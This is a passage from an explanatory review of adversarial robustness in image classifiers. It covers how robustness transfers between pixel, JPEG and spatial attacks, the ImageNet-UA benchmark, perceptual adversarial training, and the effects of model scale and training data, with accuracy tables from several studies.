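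A ResNet-50 trained on the altered images was less robust to spatial attacks than one trained on the originals, scoring 9.88% on the 775-point grid compared with 15.28%. When training included random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the scores were 24.53% and 35.42%, respectively. Wang and Horne speculate that no separate set of "spatially robust features" exists, but their results show only that features robust to PGD need not be robust to rotation. Some of the drop in grid scores also reflects worse classification overall, since clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 84.75%.

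Training on spatial attacks gives little robustness to pixel attacks. Training on rotations gave 0.0% accuracy under PGD on both of Tramèr and Boneh's datasets. Zhang and Wang's flow-trained network was robust to pixel attacks under PGD, but similar networks have not been robust under AutoAttack.

Even where pixel training leaves spatial robustness unchanged, a network trained on both attacks can be less robust to each than a specialised network, because it has to learn both. The loss seems to grow with the size of the perturbations. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and a pixel budget of 4/255, the "max" network was 1.4 points below the specialised network under the pixel attack and 7.3 below under the spatial one. With rotations of up to 180 degrees and a budget of 8/255, the best CuSP network was 7.7 and 20.7 points below. This is only a rough comparison because the networks and tests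 differ. However, the larger losses were measured with random rotations, which are an easier test than worst-case rotations, so the difference in tests is less likely to explain them.

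## Robustness to attacks absent from training

Tramèr and Boneh tested networks on the same kinds of attack used to train them. Developers often can't train on every kind of attack their networks will face, because someone may invent a new one after training ends. The best training attack is then the one that protects against the widest range of other attacks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how much protection carries over between five kinds of attack.

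### Five attacks with no common unit

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 at 224 by 224 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in the table.

| Attack | What the limit applies to | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any pixel value | 1 to 32 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 150 to 4,800 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 9,562.5 to 612,000 |
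| JPEG | Largest change to any number in the JPEG encoding | 0.03125 to 1 |
| Elastic | Largest horizontal or vertical displacement before smoothing, in pixels | 0.25 to 16 |

Each size is double the one before, which gives 32 attacks. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns, and the JPEG attack changes the strengths of those patterns.

The elastic attack is a flow attack with a fixed limit, like Zhang and Wang's, but it also blurs the flow field with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. The blur averages neighbouring vectors, which leaves them almost unchanged if they all point the same way but shrinks the typical movement to about a tenth if they point in random directions, so the attack has to move whole regions together.

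Pixel and spatial budgets have no fixed conversion, so a careless choice of sizes can produce almost any result. If the pixel attacks in a test are very weak, a network trained on warps will seem to resist them. If they are very strong, the same network will seem to have gained nothing. Kang and colleagues therefore tested a range of sizes for every attack and set the ends of each range by two rules:

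- At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate on unaltered images as one with ordinary training.
- At the largest size, the attack should greatly reduce accuracy even after training on it, or change images enough to confuse people.

This matters because, in a version of the results with deliberately mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

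Even if two attacks are matched in strength at their smallest and largest sizes, they may not match at the sizes in between, since doubling the size may strengthen one attack more than another. Kang and colleagues accept only conclusions that hold however the intermediate sizes are matched.

### How robustness transferred

For each kind of attack, the study trained networks at a range of maximum perturbation sizes. Each training image was assigned a random wrong label as the target and a random perturbation size between zero and the maximum. The study then tested the networks on all 32 attacks and arranged the accuracies in a matrix, with a row for each network and a column for each attack.

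Training on elastic warps of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against warps of those sizes but lowered it against every other kind of attack. A poor match between sizes can't explain such a broad loss, and a test at a single size could have missed it.

Kang and colleagues used 30 steps to search for harmful warps in elastic training, compared with ten for the other attacks, but were still not confident that this was enough. A better search might produce a different network. However, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports similarly poor transfer with stAdv itself. On ImageNet-100, its stAdv-trained network had 77.1% accuracy on clean images but only 1.2% under an ℓ2 attack, 3.7% under a JPEG attack and 2.9% under ReColorAdv, which changes an image's colours.

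Pixel training transferred better, and ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training. Networks trained on ℓ2 changes of 300 to 4,800 were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than those trained on ℓ∞ changes of 1 to 16, but more accurate under all the others. The network trained on ℓ2 changes of 4,800 matched or beat whichever ℓ∞-trained network did best against the stronger half of the attacks.

This may be partly because a large ℓ2 ball contains more varied changes. Each image has 150,528 pixel values. An ℓ2 limit of 4,800 lets an attack change all of them by 12 levels, or change about 350 of them from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 16 allows the first change but not the second.

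### ImageNet-UA

The follow-up benchmark, ImageNet-UA, comes from Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The 2023 revision contains 19 attacks, of which only the elastic one is not new. All of them have the form

$$x' = A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

where A is a differentiable way of altering an image and δ is a list of numbers that controls it. In the snow attack, for example, δ sets the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches for the most damaging δ, with full access to the network. Developers may not train on the test attacks.

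The score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the average accuracy under eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

Each attack has three sizes, and the main score uses the middle one. Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether the altered images still showed their original class by asking four people to label each one and taking the majority answer. People labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of altered ones correctly. Accuracy was lowest for the glitch attack, at 80.2%, and people judged another 16.0% of its images corrupted or ambiguous.

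Gradient search works well for these attacks but not for rotations. In one comparison, gradient search lowered accuracy to 7.2%, while a random search with 1,000 tries per image left it at 74.1%.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes to ImageNet images. The ℓ2 budgets use pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Budget | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
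| Unaltered images | None | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

At the largest budgets, ℓ2 training gave higher accuracy on both measures, so its advantage doesn't come from giving up more clean accuracy. The scores for individual attacks show where it does come from. The identical results at the smallest budgets may be a copying error.

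| Attack | What it changes | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Wave patterns in the JPEG encoding | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Rings laid over the image | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Positions of colours within horizontal bars | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Coloured polygons laid over the image | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | Coarseness of each block | 5.2% | 9.7% |
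| Snow | Brightness of added snowflakes | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Striped noise laid over the image | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Almost all of the difference between the ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. JPEG's cosine transform preserves ℓ2 lengths, apart from rescaling, so the JPEG attack may resemble the one used in ℓ2 training. The two networks were also equally weak against elastic warps. These results therefore give little reason to expect ℓ2 training to help against an arbitrary new attack.

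*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a more favourable result on ImageNet-100, where an ℓ2-trained network scored 22.8% under stAdv and an ℓ∞-trained one scored 4.6%. However, the ℓ2-trained network also had lower clean accuracy (75.3% compared with 81.7%), so it was probably trained on a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracies were within two points, the stAdv scores were 7.8% for ℓ2 training and 4.8% for ℓ∞. ℓ2 PGD has the best record of any single standard attack, but its protection against warps is small or uncertain.

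### Perceptual adversarial training

Another approach is to allow a set of changes broad enough to include most attacks a person would not notice. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi do this with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's activations, which agreed best with human viewers in their study.

To compute the distance, they pass both images through a network. At every position in every layer, they divide the list of activations by its ℓ2 length, so that only the relative strengths of the features count. They then divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions and join all the layers into one long vector, φ(x). The distance is

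$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2$$

Suppose a layer has two features, with activations (3, 4) at every position in the original image and (4, 3) in the altered one. After normalisation these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance computed from this layer alone is 0.28, regardless of the number of positions. If the alteration had doubled both activations to (6, 8), the distance would be zero.

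Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual min-max objective but allows any altered image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The inner search is harder than ordinary PGD, because the best step and the projection both depend on how each pixel affects thousands of activations. The training attack, Fast-LPA, avoids the problem by maximising

$$\max_{i\ne y}(z_i-z_y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

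The full attack, LPA, maximizes the lead of the highest wrong logit over the correct one, minus a penalty that applies only when the change to the image exceeds the limit. It tries several values of λ, the penalty's weight, and then brings the image back within the limit. Fast-LPA skips both steps, so some training images exceed the limit, but training is nearly as fast as standard adversarial training.

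PAT can compute the distance from the activations of the network being trained or from those of a separate AlexNet. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both versions with ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | stAdv | Colour | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
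| Unaltered images | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, "avg" | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All four, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
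| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

PAT with the network's own activations matched the union accuracy of "max" training in a quarter of the time, without training on any of the four test attacks. Its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. PAT with AlexNet's activations had the best union accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 12.4 points lower than that of "max" training. Both versions of PAT were much less robust to the ℓ∞ attack than ℓ∞ training.

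The AlexNet version also scored 10.6 points higher than stAdv training against the stAdv attack, which is surprising. The stAdv and colour scores do not come from AutoAttack, so a stronger search for adversarial examples might lower them.

The advantage was larger on ImageNet-100. The AlexNet version had a union accuracy of 25.5% over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training, with almost the same clean accuracy (75.7% and 75.3%). Using the network's own activations raised union accuracy to 32.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 72.6%.

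Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to ℓ2 or stAdv attacks were also vulnerable to LPA, so the perceptual set largely covers these attacks and they are only loosely "unseen". PAT's success probably comes mainly from training on a wider set, and there is less evidence that robustness extends beyond it. The trained networks were not robust throughout that set either, since LPA lowered the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks to 2.1% and 9.8%.

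ImageNet-UA is a more independent test because most of its attacks were designed after PAT appeared. On its ImageNet-100 version, PAT scored 26.2%, with a clean accuracy of 75.0%, and the ℓ2-trained network scored 25.0%, with a clean accuracy of 71.6%. The main text gives the best pixel-trained score as 22.6%, which would make the gain larger. A limit on visible change may give less protection against attacks that people can see, such as snow and coloured polygons.

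### Other changes to training

Kaufmann and colleagues also combined PAT with a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features. This raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. *Position* (2024) describes the same trade-off for this kind of regularisation. It adds that there is little theory to predict which new attacks a given defence will resist, so developers have to find out by testing.

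PixMix is a method for augmenting training images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding it to ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, though on a smaller network. MNG, which learns what noise to add while training on several pixel norms, reached a UA2 of 51.1%, 11.3 points above the ℓ∞-trained network in the same comparison. Its clean accuracy was 88.9%.

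### Larger models and more data

Newer networks do much better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-UA. In the table, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. The ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
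| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | None | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

In the adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose under both the attacks used in training and those absent from it, but the gap between the two accuracies did not shrink. It was 29 points for ResNet-50, 36 for ConvNeXt-base and 31 for ViT-base.

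The large networks without adversarial training seem even more robust to warps. Under the elastic attack, DINOv2 scored 42.6% and ConvNeXt-V2-huge 42.5%, compared with 26.3% for the adversarially trained ViT-base. But DINOv2's results under ℓ∞ PGD show signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, while AutoAttack's stronger attacks lowered it to 0.0% at every budget. Since ImageNet-UA also relies on plain PGD, DINOv2's high UA2 may be partly an artefact of gradient masking.

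Increasing network size improves robustness up to a point. When ConvNeXt-V2 grew from 28.6 million to 198 million parameters, UA2 rose from 9.8% to 19.1% and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 85.8%, but the still larger "huge" version scored lower on UA2. Adding the much larger ImageNet-22K dataset to the 198-million-parameter network's training raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but UA2 by only 0.1.

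More data helped considerably when combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With 50 million generated images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a wide residual network scored 51.5% on UA2 and 92.4% on unaltered images. A network of the same size, trained at the same budget without those images, scored 37.3% and 89.3%. The training procedures may have differed in other ways, so the extra data may not explain all of the 14-point gain on UA2.

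More recent evidence also suggests that increasing model size improves robustness more than adding training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images, including DINOv2, beat others trained on much larger collections. Adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes in structure but not in colour.

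These tests used random noise, geometric masks, changed objects, common corruptions and changes of style. None used the network's gradients to find the worst case, so the results provide little evidence about how scale affects resistance to an optimised warp. Together with the ImageNet-UA results, they suggest that larger models have raised accuracy on unfamiliar changes, though it remains lower than on familiar ones.

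Developers can also update a network once they learn of a new attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* compares this with training on ℓ2, stAdv, ℓ∞ and colour attacks from the start. Full "max" training took 14.6 hours and reached 55.3% union accuracy and 83.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs with the same rule took 3.6 hours and reached 44.8% and 82.8%, respectively. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on a single attack reached at most 34.5% union accuracy, so an update needs to include the older attacks as well as the new one.
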